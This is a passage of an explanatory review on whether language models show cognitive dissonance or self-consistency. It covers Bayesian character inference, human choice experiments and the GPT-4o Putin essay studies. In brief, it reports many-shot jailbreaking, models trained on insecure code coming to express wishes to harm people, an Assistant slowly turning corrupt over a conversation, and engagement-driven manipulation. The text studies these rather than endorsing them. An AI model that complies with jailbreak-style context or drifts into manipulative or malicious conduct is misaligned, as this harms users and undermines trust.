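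The sampler, the software that draws the words, can also depart from the model's predictions. Many services sharpen those predictions using a setting called the temperature, T. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged, and a lower one favours words that were already likely. If we treat each line in the example as a single draw, setting T to 0.5 lowers the chance of an opinionated first line from 0.125 to 0.02. The expected probability of the opinionated character after the first line then falls from 0.05 to 0.027, so the average conversation drifts towards caution. But after three opinionated lines, the same setting raises the chance of a fourth from 0.56 to 0.62, and the average drifts towards the opinionated character. The model updates on each line as though it had come from the unsharpened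 predictions, so the sampler's bias accumulates.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, observed a related effect in the base model of Llama 3.1 70B. They had the model continue passages of web text at several temperatures and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is how widely the predictions spread over possible next words. As the text grew, the entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature.

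A third source is the text the model learned from. Characters in novels change, and people in arguments often grow more insistent, whereas the example assumed that a character speaks the same way throughout. A model that has learned these patterns will predict them, so its conversations can all move in one direction even if its expected probability for each kind of story stays fixed. Marks and colleagues consider a worrying version, in which a model writes the Assistant into a story like *Breaking Bad*, where a decent character slowly becomes corrupt. The Assistant would not have planned this, and nothing in its character at the start of the conversation would reveal it.

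### From simulators to one trained character

Asvin G. and Lindsey credit Janus with the idea that a model can run many characters. In 2022, Janus described models as simulators when they are trained only to predict. On this view, the network is like a set of physical laws, and the characters are like things that happen under those laws. The network can produce a character with almost any goal, and it has no preference about which character appears or what happens to that character.

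Shanahan and colleagues developed this into an account of chatbots. The simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, but its characters can act as though they do. They argue that a user can coax a chatbot into making threats because the training text contains people who make threats along with people who don't, and that the model has no real self for the threats to reveal. The simulated motive fits easily into this account. Their argument was mainly about base models, however, and the assistants people use have had a great deal of further training.

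Marks and colleagues extend the account to those assistants by treating post-training as another round of inference. Before post-training, the model already has many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, including that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. When developers train it to give reply y to message x, hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y gain probability and the others lose it. The resulting distribution over characters is the prior for each conversation (the 0.95 and 0.05 in the example), and the conversation then updates it. Marks and colleagues apply this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the context with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. In their account, these examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

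Some of the best support comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. For instance, models trained to put security holes into code later expressed a wish to harm people. This makes sense if the training raised the probability of a malicious character, since such a character would be more likely to write sabotaged code. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on essentially the same code no longer had the broad effect. Writing insecure code on request is poor evidence of malice, just as giving an opinion on request is poor evidence that an assistant is opinionated.

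Asvin G. and Lindsey object that post-training may change more than the probabilities of the characters. During pretraining, a model never affects the text it reads, and it has as much reason to predict one speaker as another. Post-training usually trains the model only on the Assistant's turns, and often rewards them for solving a task or pleasing a judge instead of for being likely text. A model trained this way might benefit from treating the Assistant's words as its own actions, planning them ahead and recognising them when they later appear in its context. Asvin G. and Lindsey call this a shift from simulation to "enaction".

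In one test, Llama 3.1 70B answered eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, 50 times each. After post-training, the model returned to the same few topics much more often than the base model did. It also makes more confident predictions after its own text than after text by other models. The first result changes what to expect in the game of twenty questions, because a model that would nearly always name the same object has in effect chosen it before the first question. But a very lopsided prior over characters would produce the same result, so the result does not refute the account of Marks and colleagues.

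Marks and colleagues themselves report an experiment that is harder to explain by text prediction alone. They wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks it gets. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's sentence. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured whichever result led to a task that the Assistant preferred, while the base model usually put both near 50 percent. A neutral predictor of the user's words should not show this bias, since the Assistant's preferences do not affect a coin toss.

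Marks and colleagues conclude that it is somewhat too strong to treat post-training purely as an update on evidence about characters. They leave open whether the network is still a neutral simulator with a few added habits, contains a simple mechanism that selects characters to serve some purpose of its own, or has goals that go well beyond any character it plays. Such a mechanism might, for example, switch among characters to keep users engaged even when no single character has that aim. For motivated self-consistency to be a state of the network itself, the network would have to be more than a neutral simulator. The coin experiment suggests that post-training can add something more, but in that experiment it added a preference between tasks, not a dislike of contradiction.

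### Does behaviour in context follow Bayes' rule?

If a model infers its character from the text, the log odds of a character should start at a value set by the prior and rise with each line that fits. The probability should then follow an S-shaped curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, using small post-trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which a user asked whether a statement was something the assistant would say, and the assistant answered as a psychopath, a narcissist or a nihilist might. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same character.

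The curves were S-shaped, and this formula described them well:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b reflects the prior, N is the number of exchanges and γ is the weight of the evidence. An α above zero means evidence adds up more slowly than in the example with two characters. If α were 0.5, three opinionated lines would count as only about 1.7, and would raise the probability of the opinionated character to 0.54 instead of 0.92. Discounting the lines this way could be sensible, because lines by one speaker are not independent. A cautious assistant that has given one firm opinion about a kitchen is probably more likely than usual to give another.

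Many theories would predict an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone is modest evidence. Bigelow and colleagues also added a pattern associated with the character to the models' internal activity. In their theory, this changes the prior and should shift the whole curve towards fewer or more exchanges by a predictable amount. The curve shifted as predicted, and when the formula included a term for the added pattern, its predictions for data it had not been fitted to correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.98. However, the answers in the context were prefilled, so the experiment tested how models respond to evidence about the Assistant, but not what happens when they generate that evidence themselves.

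*Stories in Space* (2026) studied stories, which are less regular than a list of questions and answers. It measured a model's beliefs about concepts such as happiness after each sentence and found that they moved along smooth paths. That supports gradual updating in free text, but the updates could be smooth without following Bayes' rule. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that when a model is only given earlier questions and answers in its context, it often expresses beliefs that are inconsistent with them.

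Falck and colleagues used coin tosses, rather than characters, to test how models behave when they read their own output. They gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 the results of 50 tosses and had them repeatedly generate further tosses. If the models reasoned as Bayesians, the average of the generated tosses should have stayed constant. It mostly did over 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but it drifted more often over 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, the average clearly failed to stay constant even in short runs for every model except GPT-3.5. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from context is not Bayesian.

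They point out that rare errors can accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step has a 22 percent chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps, and a 63 percent chance in 100. This is another possible cause of drift that involves no motive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on the coin task than the largest GPT-3 model, and Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may be the cause. All these models are several years old, and a failure to imitate coin tosses may have little to do with how a model keeps a character consistent.

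A closer test would start many identical conversations and count how many end in each character. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use a similar method on networks trained on artificial sequences from known sources. They repeatedly let a trained network generate text freely, then use the results to estimate the prior it has implicitly learned. If the same method were applied to the assistant in the example, about one conversation in twenty should become opinionated. A much larger share would mean that something besides inference was pushing the assistant that way.

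The nearest thing to such a test for opinions comes from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. They had models reason at length about forecasting questions, contested claims from an online debating forum and the acceptance of academic papers. Another model rated how strongly the text supported a given answer at the beginning and at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted a line to the changes:

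change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief.

For a Bayesian, β₁ should be zero, because someone who can predict which way new evidence will move them should have moved already. With a β₁ of 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 would gain 0.05 more on average than one that starts at 0.3. He and colleagues found that initial beliefs predicted the changes across many models, topics and prompts, and that models generally moved further in the direction they already leaned.

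This resembles the assistant that hardens its view of green, and ideal inference about a character would not produce it. The ratings are based on what the models wrote, so a model that opens with a polite hedge and then states a view it would have given anyway would also get a positive score. But on questions with known answers, higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, so at least some of the added confidence was probably unjustified. Models may have learned the habit from people, whose written arguments often end by endorsing the view they began with, but a motive to defend an earlier opinion would produce the same slope.

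## What does each explanation predict after a reset, in a new session and under rewording?

The two explanations make the same predictions about the kitchen conversation as it stands, but their predictions may differ once somebody clears the context, summarises it or rewords it. If the motive is human-like, its expected effect in those cases depends on how long a choice influences the people who made it, and on whether it still influences them after they have forgotten it.

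### Choices that people forget

Much of the human evidence comes from the free-choice design, which Steele's record album experiment also used. People rank a set of objects, choose between some they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. The spread is the chosen object's rise in the ranking plus the rejected object's fall.

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, used this design with 12 people with amnesia who could hardly form new memories and 12 controls of similar age. Each participant ranked 15 art prints. The experimenter then showed them two pairs, the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th and those they had ranked 6th and 12th, and asked which pair they would rather hang at home. After naming foreign cities for a few minutes, the participants ranked the prints again.

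The average spread was 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 in the comparison group. It was close to zero for a second set of prints that involved no choice. Yet the patients did not know what they had chosen. Of the prints that participants correctly recognized as part of the choice, the comparison group correctly labelled 91 percent as chosen or rejected, and the patients 44 percent, no better than guessing. In a second experiment, the spread was nearly the same for students who had to count tones while choosing and re-ranking (1.35 places) as for students who could ignore the tones (1.32).

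Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a choice can change a preference more or less automatically, and that the new preference can outlast any memory of the choice. They concede that the patients' preferences may have changed while they were choosing and still had the choice in mind. Even so, the result would mean that consistency with a past act does not require a record of the act.

### The artefact in the free-choice design

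Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the design produces a spread even if nobody's preferences change. A ranking measures what people like with some error, and a choice gives more information about what they already liked. Sorting the prints into chosen and rejected therefore also sorts them by the errors in their rankings.

Suppose a group of people all rank one print 7th and another 9th. Half of them truly like the first print better, by four places, and the other half like the two equally. The average true gap is then two places, which matches the ranking. The first half all choose the print they ranked 7th, and the second half choose at random, so three quarters of the whole group choose it. The average true gap among those three quarters is (½ × 4 + ¼ × 0)/¾ = 2.67 places. If a second ranking is right on average, their chosen print will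 gain 0.67 of a place on the other one. The remaining quarter chose the print they ranked 9th but like equally well, so theirs will gain two places. The average spread is ¾ × 0.67 + ¼ × 2 = 1 place, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 prints twice and choose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th the first time. Half made the choice after the first ranking, as in the usual design, and half made it after the second, when it could no longer affect the rankings. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when they chose after the first ranking and 0.94 when they chose after the second, a difference just short of the usual threshold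 for statistical significance.

Chen and Risen apply this to the amnesia study. Students who have not yet made a choice have none to remember, and their rankings spread too, so the patients' spread may only show what they already preferred. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the mathematical proof behind the criticism is incorrect as stated, though they could recover part of it, and the two experiments do not depend on the proof.

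Later researchers adopted the corrected design, and most still find that choices change preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies free of the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and estimated an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. One large exception, in *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), used lotteries for real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse, so the experimenters in effect decided at random who would choose the target. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery. Those who had chosen the target before picked it no more often than those who had rejected it. However, taking the obviously better of two lotteries involves no sacrifice that could cause discomfort and is poor evidence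 of a person's tastes, so neither dissonance nor self-perception gives a strong reason to expect an effect.

Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) re-examined the question about memory in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, this time controlling for the artefact. They asked people to rate holiday destinations and choose between them, and later tested whether participants remembered each choice. In 20 healthy adults, and in 12 patients with a milder memory impairment than the earlier patients, choosing before the second rating increased the spread only for remembered choices. For choices the patients had forgotten, the spread was large, but it was just as large when they chose after both ratings.

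This is better evidence than the first amnesia study, but it has weaknesses. The patients remembered only 27 percent of their choices, when guessing would have scored 25 percent, although a stricter criterion for remembering gave the same pattern. Chammat and colleagues also measured memory without manipulating it, so people may have remembered the choices they had thought about most. In a brain scanner, the left hippocampus, which is important for recalling events, was more active when people re-rated items from choices they remembered. Chammat and colleagues take this to mean that people change a preference when they rate the object again and recall having chosen it, which they note is closer to self-perception than to Festinger's account. If they are right, people need access to the earlier act, much as a language model does.

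### Lasting effects, and answers that people never gave

When people do remember a choice, it may affect their preferences for years. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Sharot, Fleming and colleagues asked 39 students in London to rate 80 holiday destinations. About half of the students then chose between destinations they had rated equally, and a computer chose at random for the others. Two and a half to three years later, students who had made their own choices still rated the chosen destinations higher than they had at first, but the computer's choices had no such effect.

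Only nine students from each group came back, so this is weak support for an effect lasting years. Sharot and colleagues tried to control for the artefact by having the second group make free choices at the end. Chammat and colleagues object that these choices came years after the first ratings, whereas the first group had chosen within minutes. The two sets of choices may therefore not be equally good evidence of what people liked at the start.

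Experimenters can also avoid the artefact by misleading people about what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13 percent of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26 percent when later reports are included. In the remaining trials, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

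The explanations people give for their choices affect their later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people went through the same pairs of faces a second time. They chose the same face again in 93 percent of normal trials, but in 57 percent of trials where the experimenter had swapped the photographs, and in 44 percent of the swapped trials where they had not noticed the swap. Because the experimenter decides when to swap, the difference between 93 and 57 percent can't come from what people preferred beforehand.

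In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried this with political opinions, which are usually more stable than opinions about faces. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Some participants only read the answers out, while others also gave their reasons. They could correct any answer that looked wrong.

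Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they rated the same proposals again a few minutes later, about 70 percent of their ratings on these items had moved to the opposite side of the scale. A week later, 41 percent were still on the opposite side in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second, compared with 12 and 17 percent for answers that the tablet had not altered.

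People who accept a false answer probably had weaker opinions to begin with, so the fairest measure also includes the answers that people corrected. On that measure, the alteration moved opinions by 12 or 13 points within minutes and by roughly 5 to 7 points after a week. Strandberg and colleagues also report that giving reasons considerably increased the change among accepted answers. Across all altered answers, however, the increase was small and could be due to chance. People who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations, so the larger change among accepted answers may be partly due to which answers were left to compare.

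Other results on how long the effect lasts are mixed. Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found with faces, in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had gone within a week. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in how people intended to vote. People were also less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration, so some trace of the real answer must have remained. *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) suggests that memory is involved when the effect persists. People who had accepted an altered answer later remembered giving an answer changed in that direction 68 percent of the time.

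A person who moves towards an answer they never gave is being consistent with what they believe they did. This fits self-perception easily, and it also fits a motive to be consistent if the discomfort depends on which acts people believe are theirs. Researchers testing a model therefore cannot assume that a human-like motive would be triggered only by text the model wrote.

### The predictions for language models

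A person's choice could persist through a memory of making it, a real change in preference, or lingering discomfort. Lieberman and colleagues think their patients kept the changed preference after losing the memory. In a language model these are not separate, because anything it computes about the kitchen, including any state that works like tension, depends on the text in its context.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts for the earlier answer's effect on later replies.

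| What changes | Motivated self-consistency | Predictive coherence | Simulated motive | Can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | The effect disappears | The effect disappears | The effect disappears | No |
| New session with stored memory | It returns if the notes record the commitment | It returns as far as the notes are evidence about the assistant | It returns if the notes give the character something to defend | No |
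| Compaction | It lasts if the summary keeps the commitment | It shrinks or grows with the evidence in the summary | It lasts if the summary keeps the commitment | No |
| Deletion or replacement of the earlier answer | It follows the answer now in the context | The same | The same | No |
| Transcript written by someone else | It is weaker than for the model's own conversation, if the model can tell the two apart | It is equally strong if the text is equally informative | It is equally strong for an equally defensive character | Yes, between the first explanation and the other two |
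| Reworded question | It survives if the contradiction does | It survives if the model tracks opinions, and fades if it tracks wording | It survives if the contradiction does | Only if the effect fades |
| Reworded earlier statement | It stays the same if the commitment does | It changes if the wording suggests a different speaker | It changes if the wording suggests a less defensive speaker | In part |
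| Unrelated affirmation or excuse | It weakens | It stays the same | It weakens if the character responds as people do | Yes, between predictive coherence and the other two |

### Why a reset cannot decide

In the example with two possible characters, three opinionated lines raised the probability of the opinionated assistant from 0.05 to 0.92. A reset returns it to 0.05, and the probability that the next line is opinionated falls from 0.56 to 0.125. A model with a strong motive to defend green would return to its starting behaviour just as completely, because the reset removes whatever the motive was responding to. The reset is more thorough than any amnesia in a person, and is more like returning someone's whole brain to its condition before the choice.

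A model with no stored state loses the effect at a reset, whether or not it had a motive during the session. But if the assistant still favoured green more than usual after a reset, something outside the context must have kept the preference, such as a saved note or new training.

Every explanation predicts that notes carried into a new session will bring the effect back. If a note is as much evidence of an opinionated assistant as the three original lines were, the new session starts at 0.92. If a motive for self-consistency causes the effect, it should depend on whether the note attributes the advice to the assistant or to somebody else. Predictive coherence also predicts this, because a note about another person's advice is poor evidence about the assistant.

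The effect of compaction depends on how much evidence the summary keeps. If it keeps one line's worth, the probability is 0.24, and two more opinionated lines would bring it back to 0.92. Compaction could also make drift worse if the summary exaggerates. If the assistant leaned slightly towards green and the summary describes it as strongly in favour, that could count for as much as four lines and raise the probability to 0.99. If drift varied with the amount of evidence in the summary, and not just with whether the summary mentions the commitment, that would not rule out a motive, because in Festinger's formula dissonance also grows with the weight of what a person knows.

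Deleting one of the three lines lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.65, and replacing it with a cautious line lowers it to 0.46. If somebody edits the assistant's reply to recommend cream, all three explanations predict that the assistant will later defend cream. The motive explanation predicts this because people in choice blindness experiments often defend a substituted answer too. People may keep some trace of their real answer, as the lower confidence in Argentina suggests, but a model that reads the edited text from the beginning keeps none unless a later message refers to the original. Editing is still a useful check because it can show that the earlier answer, and not the topic alone, causes the later defence.

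### What rewording can reveal

Suppose the user asks "Should I go with cream, then?" in one test and "Is there anything wrong with what my flatmate wants?" in another. Both questions challenge the earlier advice equally, so a motive to avoid contradicting it should affect both answers. Predictive coherence allows either result, depending on what the model has learned to predict. If the model bases its predictions on what a character believes, the opinion will survive the new wording. If it mostly continues surface patterns, such as the phrase "I'd go with green", the opinion may fade when that phrase no longer fits the question. Fading would therefore count against both kinds of motive, but survival would be compatible with everything in the table.

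Rewording the earlier statement is a little more informative. The assistant can recommend green bluntly or politely and commit itself equally either way. In the example, the blunt line was six times as likely to come from the opinionated character as from the cautious one, which raised the probability of the opinionated character from 0.05 to 0.24. If the polite version is only one and a half times as likely, it raises that probability to 0.07. Predictive coherence therefore allows tone to matter even when the advice stays the same, while a motive that responds to the commitment does not. It is hard to show that two wordings commit the assistant equally, because a polite recommendation is usually easier to withdraw.

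### The tests that can decide

Giving the model a transcript written by someone else can help separate a motive in the network from the other two explanations. If the words and speaker labels are identical, the model performs the same computation whoever wrote them, so no explanation can predict a difference. The comparison needs texts that the model could tell apart, such as its own advice on green and similar advice from another model, both placed in the assistant's turn. If the model defends its own advice more, that favours a motive, provided that both texts reveal the same amount about the speaker's opinion. If it defends both equally, that counts against a motive only if the model can recognise its own text, because people who don't notice a swap also defend what isn't theirs.

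In a variant that avoids the problem of recognition, the model continues a forum thread in which a user called Dana has recommended green and another user now argues for cream. If predictive coherence explains the drift, Dana should hold to her opinion about as firmly as the Assistant would, provided the text is equally informative about each of them. The result should be the same if the model is simulating a motive and Dana seems as defensive as the Assistant. If the model itself wants to stay consistent with its own acts, the Assistant should hold to its opinion more firmly than Dana does.

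The most direct test is an affirmation or excuse that gives no information about paint, because a motive, by definition, can be relieved by something other than repair. The affirmation might be praise for a computer program that the assistant wrote earlier in the session. The excuse might be a remark that this chat interface tends to make assistants uneasy, which, like the misleading pill, would offer another source for the tension.

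Praise could still make the assistant friendlier, and a friendlier assistant might give way to the flatmate for that reason alone. The test therefore needs conversations in which the assistant never recommended green, and neutral text of the same length as the praise. Let L be the log odds that the assistant recommends green at the end. The quantity of interest is

d = [L(remark, neutral) − L(no remark, neutral)] − [L(remark, praise) − L(no remark, praise)].

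The first bracket is the effect of the earlier remark after neutral text, and the second is its effect after praise. If the remark adds 2.0 to the log odds after neutral text and 1.2 after praise, d is 0.8, meaning that praise has reduced the remark's effect. A general increase in friendliness appears in both terms of the second bracket and cancels out. Under predictive coherence, d should be close to zero, as long as the praise does not change how the remark reads. Under either kind of motive, d should be positive.

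Some of the small experiments on affirmation in people used the free-choice design, in which Chen and Risen identified an artefact. They concede that this artefact does not obviously explain why affirmed people show less spread. Because the human evidence is so thin, finding that praise had no effect on a model would be better evidence about the model than about how it differs from people.

A positive d would not show whether the motive belongs to the network or to the character. An experimenter could test this by having the model write two characters who have both recommended green, one who hates to be wrong and one who changes his mind cheerfully. If the motive is only simulated, praise should make the first character less insistent on green but have little effect on the second, who has no such motive to relieve. If the motive is in the network, it should affect both characters to some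 degree, and praise should make both less insistent.

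## Did GPT-4o show cognitive dissonance, or only sensitivity to its context?

Lehr and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other by giving GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, the essay procedure that psychologists use on people. They asked it to write about Vladimir Putin because they reasoned that a model trained on so much text about a famous leader should have stable views of him, whatever it had just written.

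### The essays about Putin

The first study consisted of 150 conversations. In 100 of them, the researchers asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words to use in a future experiment. They told it that it was free to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had some essays of one kind and needed more of the other. This produced 50 essays for Putin and 50 against. In the remaining 50 conversations, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

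The researchers then told the model that they were moving on to an unrelated task, and that it should disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. This was partly to keep it from guessing what they wanted to hear. GPT-4o rated him from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no rating could influence another. The average rating of his leadership was 4.7 after an essay in his favour, 3.9 after the essay on statistics and 3.2 after an essay against him.

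The second study varied whether GPT-4o had a choice. Half of its 900 conversations used the earlier messages. In the other half, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay and added "I insist". The table gives the average of the four ratings, in standard deviations from the overall average. Each group had 150 conversations.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
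| On the normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of essay was 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it had one, which is about a third larger. On the original scale, the average gap grew from about 1.0 to 1.4 points.

Lehr and colleagues also express each gap as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the groups. d was 3.23 without a choice and 4.18 with one. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) quotes Lehr as calling the effects "enormous" compared with those in the classic research on people. This comparison is misleading because repeated runs of one model vary much less than a group of people does. In a pilot study with 15 conversations per group, offering a choice widened the gap only from 2.4 to 2.9 points, but d rose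 from 5.9 to 18.8 because nearly every conversation ended in the same rating.

### The argument from choice

Lehr and colleagues accept that the first study has a simple explanation. Favourable text about Putin makes more favourable text likely, and this could happen without anything like a drive for consistency. But they argue that such a "context window effect" should be equally strong whether the model chose which essay to write or was told which to write. When they began their pilot studies, they thought choice was unlikely to matter. When it did, they concluded that GPT-4o had a functional analogue of the human drive for consistency, and of a self that made the choice.

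They do not claim that the model feels discomfort. They think the most likely explanation is "a kind of emergent mimicry" of people, which is closer to a simulated motive than to a motive in the network itself. They also accept that context may explain the shift under orders, so their case for more than sensitivity to context rests on the additional third.

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and then responded to the better arguments. To check this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on their clarity, how favourable they were to him, what the writer seemed to think of him, and how satisfying a reader who agreed would find them. They had meant to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to call the favourable ones persuasive. Adjusting for the four ratings reduced the effect of choice only from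 0.56 to 0.53 standard deviations.

The ratings were crude, and most essays scored close to 7 for clarity, which left little variation to adjust for. Still, tone alone cannot explain the results for the essays against Putin. Claude rated these essays slightly milder when GPT-4o had a choice, yet GPT-4o then rated Putin more harshly.

The idea that GPT-4o was trying to please the user also doesn't fit the result well. A user who insists on a favourable essay probably likes Putin, whereas one who needs more essays of one kind for an experiment may have no opinion. If GPT-4o were telling users what they wanted to hear, its ratings should have shifted more when it was ordered to write the essay.

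### The reply from Cummins, Elson and Hussey

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context window is "a fact, not a rival hypothesis". Everything a model writes depends on the text in its context, including the offer of a choice, so an effect of that offer cannot show that anything besides context influences the output. They add that small changes in wording or formatting often greatly alter a model's output, and that these effects can be explained without assuming the model has a self.

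The critics are right that Lehr and colleagues defined the alternative too narrowly. A tendency for favourable text to follow favourable text would not depend on choice, but a model that predicts what a particular speaker will say next could respond to any information about the speaker, including whether they had a choice. This objection still does not rule out a motive, because a model with a state that worked like tension would also have to compute that state from its context. Calling the result a context effect does not settle the dispute, which is about what the model computes.

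Cummins and colleagues also reran the first study three times, once through the chat interface and twice through the API, which lets a program send messages to the model. In each rerun, either the model wrote the essay or the user's message supplied it. The third rerun put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with each part labelled as the user's or the model's. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay's position in every version, including those in which it had written none of the text.

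This shows that a model need not have written an essay to be influenced by it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Lehr and colleagues make, because the first study didn't vary choice, so the reruns didn't either. A shift after both kinds of essay also doesn't mean the shifts were equal. People can be persuaded by somebody else's essay too, but that doesn't mean writing their own has no further effect.

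Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had written of mimicry and explicitly said that their results do not indicate sentience. In the abstract, they also report new data that they say "invalidate" the letter's claim about the evidence.

An experiment that varied both authorship and choice could help settle the dispute. The user could supply an essay and say either that they had written it freely or that an employer had ordered them to. If GPT-4o's ratings moved further after the freely written essay than after the ordered one, choice would be working as a sign that any writer means what they say. If choice affected the ratings only when GPT-4o had written the essay, that would be much better evidence of something like commitment.

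### What the offer of a choice changed

The two sets of messages in the second study differed in more than whether they offered a choice. Both began by mentioning essays for and against Putin. The message offering a choice then explained why the researchers needed more of one kind, and its final request still mentioned both. The other message gave no explanation, mentioned only one side after the opening and required an essay supporting it. A model conditions on every word, including details like these that might be minor to a person.

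The 12 pilot studies give some idea of how much the wording matters. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay in all of them, but the effect of choice was less consistent. It appeared in the first two pilots and was unclear in the next two. The researchers then had GPT-4o acknowledge, before it rated anyone, that it had or had not chosen freely, and the effect appeared in four of the next five. It was also clearer when they told the model to disregard the essay, so they kept that instruction for the main studies. Harvard Gazette reports that essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi confirmed the result, but these were pilots of 80 to 120 conversations, and the first one about Xi found no significant effect of choice.

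All this suggests that the effect in the second study depends on how the messages are worded. The result still doesn't look like a fluke, because the effect was clear and Lehr and colleagues registered their plan before collecting those 900 conversations.

The last pilot, with about 20 conversations per group, is the most informative on this point. It compared offering GPT-4o a choice with giving it the usual order and with a milder message saying it had been randomly assigned to write one kind of essay. Choice widened the gap between essays by 0.91 standard deviations relative to the order, but by only 0.52 relative to random assignment. Lehr and colleagues suggest that an order makes the lack of choice more obvious. The order's insistent tone could also have had an effect, but it can't explain the whole result, because some of the effect remained when the milder message was used instead.

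In another branch of the same pilot, GPT-4o had to say whether it had chosen freely. Even when the researchers had offered it a choice, it often answered that it had none, which was partly true because they had told it which essay they needed. Lehr and colleagues note that such answers should work against a drive for consistency. Yet offering a choice still widened the gap by 0.94 standard deviations compared with ordering the essay, about as much as before. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the wording of the request seems to have influenced GPT-4o more than what it then wrote about its freedom.

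### Inference about the writer

Predictive coherence can produce an effect of choice by the same reasoning that Bem applied to the speaker paid twenty dollars. Almost any assistant will write a favourable essay if the user insists, so such an essay is very weak evidence about its writer, while one written by choice is somewhat stronger evidence.

This explains why choice would add to the shift, but not why three quarters of the shift occurred without it. That part might come from the simple carry-over of favourable or unfavourable language, or from the arguments themselves, much as students may persuade themselves by thinking of reasons for higher fees. Two processes may well have contributed to the shift in GPT-4o, as Lehr and colleagues also suggest.

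Dissonance requires a contradiction, and it is not obvious that either essay contradicted GPT-4o's opinion. After it was ordered to write the essay on statistics, its four ratings averaged 4.0, the middle of the scale, but its opinions differed between questions. Looking at each question separately is therefore a more specific way to look for dissonance. The table compares GPT-4o's opinion on each question with the number of points by which choice changed each essay's effect, relative to the essay on statistics.

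| Question | Rating after ordered essay on statistics | Change after essay for Putin | Change after essay against Putin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.72 | +0.21 | −0.26 |
| Effect on Russia | 2.86 | +0.54 | −0.01 |
| Economic policies | 4.33 | +0.02 | −0.30 |
| Vision | 5.11 | +0.01 | −0.05 |

GPT-4o rated Putin as bad for Russia, and on that question choice strengthened only the effect of the favourable essay. It rated his economic policies as slightly effective, and on this question choice strengthened only the effect of the critical essay. In both cases, choice mattered when the essay went against the opinion that GPT-4o would otherwise have expressed. In their experiment with the small booth, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper found signs of discomfort in people in the same situation. This pattern is the best evidence for something like dissonance in the data on GPT-4o.

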